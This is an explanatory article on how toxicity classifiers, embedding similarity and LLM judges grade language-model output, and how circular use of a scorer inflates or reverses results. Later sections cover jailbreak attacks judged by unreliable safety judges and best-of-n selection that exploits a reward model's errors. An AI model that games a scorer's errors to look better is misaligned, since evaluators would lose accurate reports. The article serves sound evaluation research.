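# Toxicity Classifiers and Semantic Similarity Scores as Evaluation Tools, and the Risk of Circular Results

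## How classifiers and embeddings score text

Toxicity classifiers and semantic similarity scores are automatic ways to grade text. A toxicity classifier estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, usually as a number from 0 to 1. A semantic similarity score measures how close two texts are in meaning, typically a model's answer and a reference answer. Researchers use both to evaluate language models because the models produce far more text than anyone can pay people to read. One well-known toxicity test requires 2.5 million short outputs per model.

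A scorer is any model that does this kind of grading. Its errors carry over into the published results. The problem is worse if the scorer, or a closely related model, also helped to build the system under test or label the benchmark. The evaluation is then circular, because a good score may mean only that the system and the scorer make the same mistakes.

### From prompt to published number

To build *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and cut each sentence in half. A language model continues the first half, called the prompt, 25 times, which gives 2.5 million outputs in total. Each continuation is up to 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the continuations differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier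 from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, then gives each continuation a score between 0 and 1.

They counted a text as toxic if it scored 0.5 or higher. Researchers choose this cutoff, called the threshold. Others have used 0.7, often without reporting it, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of research using Perspective API that appeared shortly before the tool's planned closure at the end of 2026.

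Each prompt now has 25 scores, and two metrics boil them down. Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest of the 25 and averages these maxima over all prompts. Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation reaches the threshold. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and there are $N$ prompts, then

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j\le 25} s_{ij}$$

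$$\text{probability of toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : \max_{j\le 25} s_{ij}\ge 0.5\}$$

Both formulas use only the highest-scoring continuation, which is why the Allen Institute for AI presents the maximum as a worst-case score. Suppose a prompt leads to 24 continuations that score 0.05 and one that scores 0.62. The prompt contributes 0.62 to expected maximum toxicity and counts as a toxic case for the probability. A prompt whose continuations all score 0.45 contributes less to both metrics, although its average score is about six times as high.

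For the language model GPT-2 and the non-toxic prompts, the published scores were 0.51 and 0.48. The 0.48 is the probability that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt crosses the toxicity threshold, not the share of all outputs that were toxic. If every continuation had the same independent chance of crossing the threshold, a chance of 2.6% would be enough to produce this score, since $1-(1-0.026)^{25}\approx 0.48$. Under the same assumption, the model would score about 0.12 with five continuations per prompt. Stanford AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts* page reports results from HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite that used five continuations, and states that they are not directly comparable with the original metrics.

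Gehman and colleagues also used Perspective to build the test. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of its scale and used its scores to determine which prompts counted as toxic. But the metrics work with any scorer. *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) kept both metrics and the 25 continuations, took its prompts from another dataset, and used an open classifier, Detoxify, for its main results.

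A similarity evaluation follows the same steps. The prompt is a question or a text to translate, the scorer compares the output with a reference answer, and the evaluator either averages the similarities or counts an answer as correct if its similarity exceeds a threshold.

### From raters to a toxicity score

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) describe how to build such a classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia. They started with 63 million comments from its discussion pages. Only about 1% of a random sample contained an attack, too few to learn from, so they added comments that users blocked for personal attacks had posted around the time of the block. About 17% of those were attacks. At least ten crowd workers who had passed a short test then judged each of the 115,737 comments in the combined set.

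Ten judgements have to become one label. The label can be the majority view, or it can be the fraction, so that a comment which 7 of 10 raters considered an attack gets 0.7. The choice affects what the finished score means. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce a loss, in this case the cross-entropy, which for a label $y$ and a score $p$ is

$$-\left[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

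For $y=0.7$ this is smallest at $p=0.7$. A classifier trained on fractions therefore learns to predict the share of raters who would see an attack, while one trained on majority labels learns to predict the chance that most of them would. Researchers who reuse such data sometimes change the labels. For example, *Civil Comments*, a large public set of comments from news sites, records fractions, and *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) converts them to majority votes. An evaluation can therefore include a threshold before any scorer exists.

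Wulczyn and colleagues used simple models that count words or short strings of characters. Newer classifiers start from a network that has already learned much about language from unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then adjusts this network using labelled comments. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, trained a network to fill in missing stretches of text, drawn equally from web pages and a collection of some 4.6 billion comments and messages. They then fine-tuned it on 38 million records that people had labelled for toxicity.

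Toxicity scores depend on what the raters were asked to look for. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" which is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Raters choose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, used the same guidelines to label the 1.8 million comments of Civil Comments. Unitary fine-tuned a general language model on those comments to make *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, one of the Detoxify models. This model and Perspective come from different organisations, but both were trained on ratings collected with the same questionnaire.

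Researchers disagree on how to interpret the score. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, explains a score of 0.8 as meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Gehman and colleagues treat the score as a probability. So do Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, who add that a text scoring 0.7 is not necessarily more severe than one scoring 0.5; the classifier only rates it as more likely to be toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set in which half the comments were toxic, a proportion found in hardly any real source of text.

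A score can greatly overstate the chance that a text is toxic when toxic texts are rare. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity, or odds of 9 to 1, in a set where half the texts are toxic. In a stream where 1% of texts are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of even. By Bayes' rule, the same score then corresponds to odds of 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%.

### From text to cosine similarity

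An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to a text, with the aim of placing texts with similar meanings close together. The model splits the text into tokens and computes a vector for each. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) by default averages these token vectors (a form of pooling) to get a single vector for the whole text. The model must be trained to place similar texts near each other, because averaging alone does not do this. In one training scheme, the model receives an anchor sentence, a matching sentence and a non-matching one, and training adjusts the vectors until the anchor is closer to the matching sentence than to the other by a set margin.

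Cosine similarity then measures the angle between two embeddings:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. For $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$, the top of the fraction is $3\times4+4\times3=24$. Each vector has length $\sqrt{9+16}=5$, so the bottom is 25 and the similarity is 0.96. Doubling the first vector to $(6,8)$ leaves the similarity at 0.96, because only direction matters. The similarity ranges from −1, for opposite directions, to 1, for the same direction.

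According to Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, cosine is the most common way to compare sentence embeddings; BERTScore, a widely used variant, applies it token by token. Anyone can compute a cosine from any model's vectors, even if the model's makers didn't intend it to be informative. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compares ten models trained for this use, including MiniLM and E5-Mistral-7B, with nine that were not, including BERT and GPT-2. Some embedding models have separate modes for queries and documents, so one text can have two embeddings (*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, 2026).

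Learned metrics such as COMET and BLEURT, both from machine translation, are trained on texts that people have rated for quality, and they predict the rating a new text would get. An LLM judge is a large language model that receives grading criteria as instructions or has been fine-tuned for grading. It can grade one answer or choose between two, and it often gives a written reason. Safety scorers have also moved towards using instructed language models. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definition of forbidden content from a written policy in the prompt, so, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition.

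### Agreement with people

Researchers evaluate a scorer by comparing its results with human reference labels, which are ratings people gave to the same texts. Here are counts for 1,000 invented outputs.

| | People: toxic | People: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer flags | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Scorer does not flag | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of outputs that the raters judged toxic, here 10%, and it is the quantity that an evaluation is meant to estimate. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of toxic outputs that the scorer flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-toxic outputs that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are toxic, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Many papers combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, F1, which is 0.59 here.

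Scorer and raters agree on 890 of the 1,000 outputs. That sounds good, but when most texts are harmless, two careless graders would agree most of the time as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is what chance would produce if both sides handed out their labels at random but at their usual rates. In the table $p_e=0.17\times0.10+0.83\times0.90=0.764$, which gives a kappa of 0.53. Zero is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A real case shows how large the correction can be. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), two people checked 100 comments for personal attacks and agreed on 96 of them, and kappa was still only 0.69. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 87%.

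Every figure so far except prevalence changes with the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. An easier definition to use, from Borkan and colleagues, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. If two toxic texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-toxic ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the toxic text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

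Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If people rank four systems A, B, C, D and the scorer ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree only on B and C, so tau is $(5-1)/6\approx0.67$.

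A scorer can do well on all of these measures and still measure the wrong thing. If raters tick "toxic" whenever they see a swear word, a program that counts swear words will agree with them almost perfectly but miss every insult in polite language. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept it is named after. Hartmann and colleagues, who borrow the idea from the social sciences, describe two steps that each need support: turning a broad notion like toxicity into an explicit definition, and turning that definition into an instrument. Kappa and AUROC only compare the instrument's output with a set of labels, so showing that the labels fit the concept requires separate evidence.

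### Three forms of circularity

The simplest form of circularity is using one scorer both to shape a system and to grade it. Welbl and colleagues knowingly did this with Perspective. They removed training documents that it scored above a cutoff, trained a language model on the rest, and measured the model's toxicity with the RealToxicityPrompts metrics, which also rely on Perspective. They chose Perspective as the filter because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation. They also had people rate the outputs, which provided a check that didn't depend on Perspective. If a scorer wrongly gives high scores to a harmless dialect, the filter removes text in that dialect, the model rarely writes in it, and measured toxicity falls even though the model is no safer.

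Using two scorers does not always help, because the scorer that grades a system may be related to the one that shaped it. Related scorers share training data, labels, architecture or model family, so they tend to make the same errors. Welbl and colleagues also tried filtering the model's outputs, and they built their own filter from the language model BERT to avoid using Perspective for both filtering and evaluation. But they fine-tuned it on Civil Comments, whose raters had used Perspective's guidelines, so the filter and Perspective share the same definition of toxicity.

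An embedding model can also be related to the language model whose answers it scores. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models and how two of them were converted into embedding models, by averaging their final token vectors and continuing to train the whole network on text pairs. Someone who used these embeddings to grade a Neurograf model's answers by cosine similarity would be using a scorer from the same family.

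Checking a scorer can also be circular if the labels come from the scorer itself or a related model. Suppose a laboratory that cannot afford raters labels 50,000 comments with Perspective, trains a smaller classifier on most of them, and reports 95% agreement on the rest. That figure measures how well the small classifier imitates Perspective, and both could be wrong about the same comments. Hartmann and colleagues describe this as a recurring pattern in toxicity research. They also point to a milder version, in which human raters follow the annotation scheme used to label the scorer's training data. This version is harder to notice because real people do the labelling. Agreement with their labels shows that the scorer has learned the scheme, but not whether the scheme captures toxicity.

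## How a scorer's errors change reported rates and rankings

The scorer in the table of 1,000 invented outputs flagged 17% of them, although only 10% were toxic. For any scorer that gives a yes-or-no verdict, the flagged share is the sum of its correct flags and its false alarms. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, then

$$\text{flagged share}=\text{TPR}\cdot\pi+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)$$

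An evaluator without human labels observes only the left-hand side of the equation, the flagged share. Anyone who knows both error rates can solve for $\pi$, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) do in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, but evaluators commonly report the flagged share uncorrected.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same formula to work out the direction of the error. The flagged share is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. It is correct only where false alarms and misses happen to balance, at

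$$\pi=\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{FPR}+(1-\text{TPR})}$$

If a scorer catches 80% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, its measured toxicity rate is correct when 20% of outputs are toxic and too high when fewer are. Few language models come close to 20%, so such a scorer will nearly always overstate toxicity.

### When toxic outputs become rare

Here is what the same scorer, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, reports as a model improves.

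| True prevalence | Flagged share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 46% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 5.08% | 1.6% |

Between the second row and the fourth, true toxicity falls by 90%, but the flagged share falls by only 54%. The flagged share cannot go below 5%, because the scorer would flag 5% of outputs even from a model that wrote nothing toxic. Precision falls from 64% to 14%, so six out of seven flagged outputs in the fourth row are harmless. The scorer is the same in both rows, but in the fourth it has fewer toxic outputs to catch and slightly more harmless ones to flag by mistake.

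A scorer's precision depends on the sample used to measure it. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) checked one automatic scorer on two samples of model answers. For answers to one of the prompts, its precision was 67% in a sample with extra difficult cases and 96% in a balanced one. Test sets for toxicity classifiers usually contain far more toxic text than ordinary model output does, so the published precision is higher than an evaluator will get on that output.

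The table also assumes that the scorer's error rates stay constant as the model improves, which is probably optimistic. Developers tend to remove the crudest toxicity first. If the remaining 1% is subtle enough that the scorer catches only 40% of it, the flagged share is 5.35% and precision is about 7%.

Current models mostly belong in the lower rows. Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses when its model Claude Opus 5 receives a single harmful request. Some of the behaviours that developers monitor are rarer still. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal intent, and Platformer put that at 1.2 million of 800 million users. A scorer with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of only 1% would flag 960,000 of these users, along with almost 8 million others.

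### Comparing two systems

Many evaluations only ask which of two systems is better, and for that question some errors are harmless. If the scorer has the same TPR and the same FPR on systems A and B, subtracting one flagged share from the other gives

$$\text{flagged}_A-\text{flagged}_B=(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(\pi_A-\pi_B)$$

If a scorer flags 80% of toxic outputs and 5% of harmless ones, a true gap of 4 points in toxicity rates is measured as 3 points. The ranking stays the same as long as the scorer flags toxic outputs more often than harmless ones, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from sampling noise.

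Now let the false-positive rates differ. Model A has a prevalence of 5% and model B of 3%, so B is less toxic. The scorer catches 80% of toxic outputs from both, but it wrongly flags 2% of A's harmless outputs and 6% of B's, perhaps because B writes more dialogue or discusses more sensitive subjects. The flagged shares are

$$A:\ 0.8\times0.05+0.02\times0.95=5.9\%$$

$$B:\ 0.8\times0.03+0.06\times0.97=8.2\%$$

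B now looks worse by 2.3 points when it is really better by 2. With A's FPR at 2%, any FPR above about 3.6% for B reverses the order, so B's need not be as high as 6%.

Crayton defines a system's signed error as its false alarms minus its misses, both as shares of all outputs, and writes the distortion as the difference between the two systems' signed errors. The signed error is 1.9 − 1.0 = 0.9 points for A and 5.8 − 0.6 = 5.2 points for B. The difference of 4.3 points turns B's lead of 2 points into a deficit of 2.3. An overall accuracy figure does not show this difference because it pools both systems.

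Crayton's own data show how much a pooled figure can hide. Six models answered questions about nonexistent films, cities and scientists under six kinds of prompt, and an automatic scorer labelled whether each answer made an unsupported claim. The scorer's pooled F1 on 288 answers was 0.916, but its false-positive rate was 2.6% under one kind of prompt and 33.3% under another. Those two rates come from only 38 and 21 answers, and a statistical test could not rule out that all six prompts had the same rate. The evidence from 300 matched cases is firmer. One way of pressing the model raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points, a difference compatible with zero, according to the reference labels. No comparison changed sign when the reference labels replaced the scorer's. The reference labels also came from a language model, so they can only show that two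 automatic methods disagree.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that an LLM judge reversed the ranking of two models. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions in biology. The judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Gemma led by 4.8 points when scored against the answer key, but the judge put it 12.7 points behind. The two models differed mainly in the judge's true-positive rate, since it approved about 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's. A second judge put Gemma 11.5 points behind.

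Errors that differ between systems can also cancel. In law, Gemma's true lead was 2.6 points and Mistral Large's judgments gave 2.5, although they greatly overestimated both models. Equal error rates, the harmless case in the formula above, would have shrunk the gap to about 0.4 points, because the judge barely separated right from wrong answers in law (TPR and FPR were only about 16 points apart). But the judge also approved a larger share of Gemma's wrong answers (72%) than of Qwen's (66%), which restored most of the lost gap. Fiedler calls the agreement luck, and a reader with only the judge's output could not distinguish it from a sound measurement.

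With more than two systems, there are more pairs to get wrong. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by how often people preferred their answers, and again by an LLM judge's preferences, using 100 random subsets of the data. GPT-4.1 reproduced the human ranking in 86% of the subsets, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Gemini's average Kendall's tau was still 0.867, which is what one swapped pair out of 15 would give. The human win rates ranged from 21% to 85%. Raw scores rank systems that far apart fairly well, but they misorder the close pairs, which are usually the ones people argue about.

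It is hard to assume that a language model used as a scorer has the same error rate for every system it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others, so a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge made the same mistake. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Because the error rate depends on how closely the graded system resembles the judge, it will almost inevitably differ between systems.

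### At least one flag in 25

Probability of toxicity, the RealToxicityPrompts metric that counts a prompt if any of its 25 continuations crosses the threshold, makes false positives much more visible. Take a model that never writes anything toxic and a scorer with an FPR of 1%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag per prompt is

$$1-0.99^{25}\approx0.22$$

The harmless model scores 22%. With an FPR of 2% it would score 40%, so a one-point difference in false-positive rate between two harmless models can produce an 18-point gap in their scores. The metric also responds weakly to improvement. For the scorer in the table above, a fall in true toxicity from 10% to 1% lowers the score only from 96% to 77%, because false flags alone would produce a score of about 72%.

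The score depends heavily on whether the scorer's errors are independent. Scorers often react to a subject or a phrase, and continuations of the same prompt share both. Suppose the scorer wrongly flags 10% of continuations for one prompt in ten and none for the rest. The overall FPR is still 1%, but the harmless model's score drops to about 9%. If the scorer instead flags all 25 continuations for one prompt in a hundred and none for the rest, the score is 1%. To work out the error in this metric, an evaluator therefore needs to know how the false flags cluster as well as the FPR for single outputs.

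### Choosing outputs by their score

Taking the maximum of 25 scores picks out continuations that the scorer has overrated. Developers do something similar on purpose in best-of-n sampling, where they generate several outputs from a model and keep the one with the best score. If they then report that score, the evaluation is circular and the score is misleading.

Suppose each output has a true quality $Q$ and the scorer gives it a score $S=Q+E$, where $E$ is the error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so quality is measured in standard deviations from the average output. The variances add, so the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

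The next ingredient is the expected maximum of several draws from a standard normal distribution. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16; for 25 it is about 1.97. The best of 25 outputs therefore has an expected score of

$$1.97\times1.41\approx2.78$$

Quality and error enter the score in the same way, so each contributes an expected 1.39 to the chosen output's score. Selection did help, since the chosen output's quality is well above average, but the developer reports twice the real gain.

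The general rule is in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of reward models, which are scorers that predict human preferences and that developers use to train language models. With both means at zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S=s]=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}\,s$$

The real share of the gain is the variance of quality divided by the total variance, regardless of the number of outputs. Choosing from 4 outputs instead of 25 gives an expected score of 1.46 and an expected quality of 0.73, so half the gain is still real, although the score overstates quality by a smaller absolute amount.

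When a scorer's error variance equals the variance of true quality, its scores still correlate 0.71 with true quality. But the gain from selection depends on the variances among the 25 candidates, which usually answer the same prompt and may differ little in quality. If the standard deviation of quality among them is half that of the error, only a fifth of the gain in score is real. A scorer can thus rank outputs well across a whole benchmark, where quality varies widely, and still select mostly on error within each prompt.

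*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it used to track once people optimize for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several forms of the law. This calculation shows the regressional form, which arises whenever a measure and a goal correlate imperfectly. In the paper's example, a basketball team picks players by height alone, and although tall players are better on average, the tallest is seldom the best. This form is the easiest to correct for, because anyone who knows the two variances can discount the score accordingly.

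Hu and Tang distinguish errors that all candidates share from errors specific to each candidate. Only the second kind can inflate the result. If a scorer rates everything about medicine 0.5 too high, all 25 answers to a medical question get the same bonus, so it doesn't change which one wins. The bonus also cancels out when the developer compares the winner's score with the average candidate's.

The effect also occurs with one candidate instead of 25. Suppose a developer tries a single change and keeps it only if the score rises, and the change makes the system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error. The score will still rise about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the developer sees an average improvement of 0.53 even though the system got worse by 1. A project that tries many changes and logs only the ones it kept will show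 steady progress even if most of them made the system worse.

Filtering deletes every output the scorer flags. If the scorer has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, and 10% of a model's 1,000 outputs are toxic, filtering leaves 875 outputs, 20 of them toxic. True toxicity falls from 10% to 2.3%. But evaluating the remaining outputs with the same scorer gives a toxicity rate of 0%, and would do so however many toxic outputs the scorer had missed.

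The rule above, under which true quality always rises with the score but more slowly, assumes that errors are well behaved, for example that they follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise and then fall as they optimised harder, and concluded that some errors violated the assumptions or that other mechanisms were at work. One reason to expect this is that real errors have heavier tails than the normal distribution, so a few outputs get very wrong scores, and a search through many candidates will find them. Training against a scorer can go further than selection, since the system can learn to produce kinds of text that the scorer misjudges and that the system rarely wrote before. In practice, the overstatement can be much larger than the factor of two in the example.

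### Checking with a second scorer

The obvious remedy is to select with one scorer and report the score of another. Call them the selecting scorer and the checking scorer, and give the checking scorer the same error variance. If its errors are independent of the selecting scorer's, it has no reason to overrate the chosen output, and the expected score is 1.39, the true quality. If its errors are identical, the expected score is 2.78 again. In between, with an error correlation of $\rho$, a share $\rho$ of the selected error carries over:

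$$1.39+\rho\times1.39$$

For $\rho=0.5$ this is about 2.08. The score is still 50% too high, although its drop of a quarter may look like the inflation disappearing.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine LLM judges from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. In the model above, correlations of 0.16, 0.39 and 0.60 would give scores of 1.61, 1.93 and 2.22. The conversion is rough because the model allows errors of any size, while Kohli's judges were either right or wrong.

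Kim and colleagues found that different language models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65 when the models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. That figure may be somewhat too high, because they measured every model's error against the same human ratings, so a quirk in one rating counts as an error for all the models. They also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, even when the models come from different companies. Replacing the checking scorer with a more accurate one therefore reduces its errors but may make the remaining errors more similar to the selecting scorer's.

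A scorer that overrates confident prose will also overrate it on new prompts, so new test data cannot replace an independent scorer. New data do help when the error comes from having too few test questions, the situation Hu and Tang study. Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study a related problem outside language models, in which analysts use an estimated model to help choose a policy and then use an estimated model to predict its benefit. Such evaluations reported gains of around 60% when the true effect was zero. Accurate models, randomised data and separate samples for choosing and evaluating the policy did not prevent this, even in combination.

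Circularity can also produce a wrong ranking, because it inflates one system's score but not its rivals' scores. Suppose a competitor's model writes one output per prompt, with no selection, and has a true average quality of 2.0. Scoring errors average out to zero for this model, so both scorers report 2.0. The best-of-25 system is worse, with a true quality of 1.39, but the selecting scorer gives it 2.78. The checking scorer, with its error correlation of 0.5, gives it 2.08, which also puts it ahead. A reader who sees the two scorers agree would have little reason to doubt the result.

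## Toxicity and safety scorers compared with human ratings

The calculations so far used mostly invented error rates. Researchers measure real ones by having people rate the same outputs a scorer graded. Agreement ranges from barely better than guessing to 98%, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers chose the outputs.

### Perspective and detoxified models

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues compared ways of reducing toxicity in a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The model was trained on C4, a large collection of web text. They filtered the training data with Perspective, filtered the outputs with BERT, and steered the model as it wrote, using a small toxicity classifier applied to the model's internal activations. The strictest training filter, with a cutoff of 0.05, kept only 22% of the documents. The output filter allowed up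 to four continuations and stopped at the first with a very low toxicity score.

According to the RealToxicityPrompts metrics, the three methods together reduced the probability of toxicity from 44% to 1% for non-toxic prompts and from 87% to 8% for toxic ones.

The researchers then collected human ratings of 300 continuations from the plain model and 300 from each combination of methods. At least three people from a pool of 49 judged each continuation on whether it added to the toxicity of its prompt. High scores had become so rare that a random sample would have contained hardly any, so the researchers included extra high-scoring continuations and weighted the ratings to compensate. The raters agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the plain model and 0.48 overall, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

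The detoxified models had lower average toxicity in both human ratings and Perspective scores, and the methods ranked in roughly the same order on both measures. This is good evidence that Perspective could track large improvements.

Perspective did much worse on individual outputs with high scores. Among continuations it scored above 0.75, people rated far fewer as toxic than expected from the scores, and the gap grew as detoxification became stronger. For the strongly detoxified models, most of these continuations were false positives, which is expected when toxic outputs become rare. This doesn't show in the averages because so few outputs score that high. With all three methods combined, the researchers wanted 45 samples from the top score band and found 3, so there is very little evidence for that setting.

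Perspective also became worse at ranking outputs. For the plain model, its scores had a Spearman correlation (a measure of how well two rankings agree) of 0.49 with the human ratings. This dropped to 0.30 after the strictest training filter and to 0.17 when the researchers added the output filter. It is unclear whether circularity caused the drop. The researchers had used Perspective to choose the training data in both cases, which would remove the toxicity that Perspective detects and leave the rest. But the BERT classifier's correlation did not fall when the researchers used it to filter the plain model's outputs (it was 0.59 before and 0.62 after), and adding the steering method brought Perspective's correlation back to 0.49. With 300 samples per setting, some of this movement may be noise.

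The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the plain model's outputs and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. After the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the outputs above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 of these outputs that contained the word and judged 32% to be false positives and 34% toxic, with the rest unclear. Still, lowering this model's score further would have largely meant changing whether it mentions gay people.

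The comparison of dialects is weaker evidence than it first appears. The researchers prompted the model with tweets in African-American English and in what the dataset calls White-aligned English. The plain model's probability of toxicity was 0.72 for African-American English and 0.59 for White-aligned English, and strict filtering reduced these to 0.22 and 0.14. Human ratings of 100 continuations per setting did not show this gap, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10 for the plain model and 0.02 and 0.04 for the filtered one.

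These are different metrics, however. If continuations cross the threshold independently, a probability of 0.72 over 25 attempts corresponds to a rate of about 5.0% per output, and 0.59 corresponds to 3.5%. The 13-point gap is then only 1.5 points per output. The human averages had standard errors of 2 to 4 points, so 100 ratings could not have detected a difference that small. The ratings rule out the very large gap that a careless reader might infer from 0.72 and 0.59, but they cannot show that the difference is an artifact of Perspective's scoring.

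### Safety judges at the level of a coin flip

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and the Montreal AI institute Mila, reports a much harsher result for LLM judges that decide whether a model has complied with a harmful request. Such judges largely determine the published success rates of adversarial attacks, which are methods for getting a model past its refusals.

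The researchers sent 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, both plainly and with four kinds of attack. People graded the responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a grade of 3 or more counted as harmful. Because they graded only compliance, not accuracy, a response could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

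The paper gives the number of labelled responses as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first must be right, since the researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and paid others to label 4,272. The paper also swaps two percentages, describing the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. A harmless majority also fits the paper's remark that the number of responses falls as the harmfulness grade rises.

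The researchers tested four published judges, all from 2024, on a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right half the time. The main text gives the judges' average accuracy as 57%, but a figure caption gives it as 53%. HarmBench's own judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. A different threshold would not have made the judges reliable. One judge's AUROC on the Llama responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, and 0.5 is chance level.

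Combining the judges did not help much either. On several requests, they agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. When three judges misjudged a response, the fourth was typically right less than a third of the time, far below its usual accuracy. If the judges' errors were independent, the fourth's accuracy would not have dropped, so a majority vote among them would mostly repeat their shared mistakes.

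The errors also changed which attack looked most successful. Evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags at least one response to a request, so an attack that makes thousands of attempts is more likely to be counted as successful because of a false positive. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

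That correction is too severe when a request has several flagged responses. If the judge flags at least one response for 90% of requests and has a precision of 22%, multiplying the two gives a success rate of 20%. But if each of those requests has five flagged responses and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five is truly harmful is $1-0.78^5\approx0.71$, and the success rate is 64%. Errors on the same request are rarely independent, so the true rate is probably between 20% and 64%. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request before declaring success.

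### What the labelled sample leaves out

The largest problem with the study is that people labelled only the responses flagged by a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, which graded every response first. The researchers did this because some attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, nearly all of which failed, and paying people to read all the refusals would have used up the budget.

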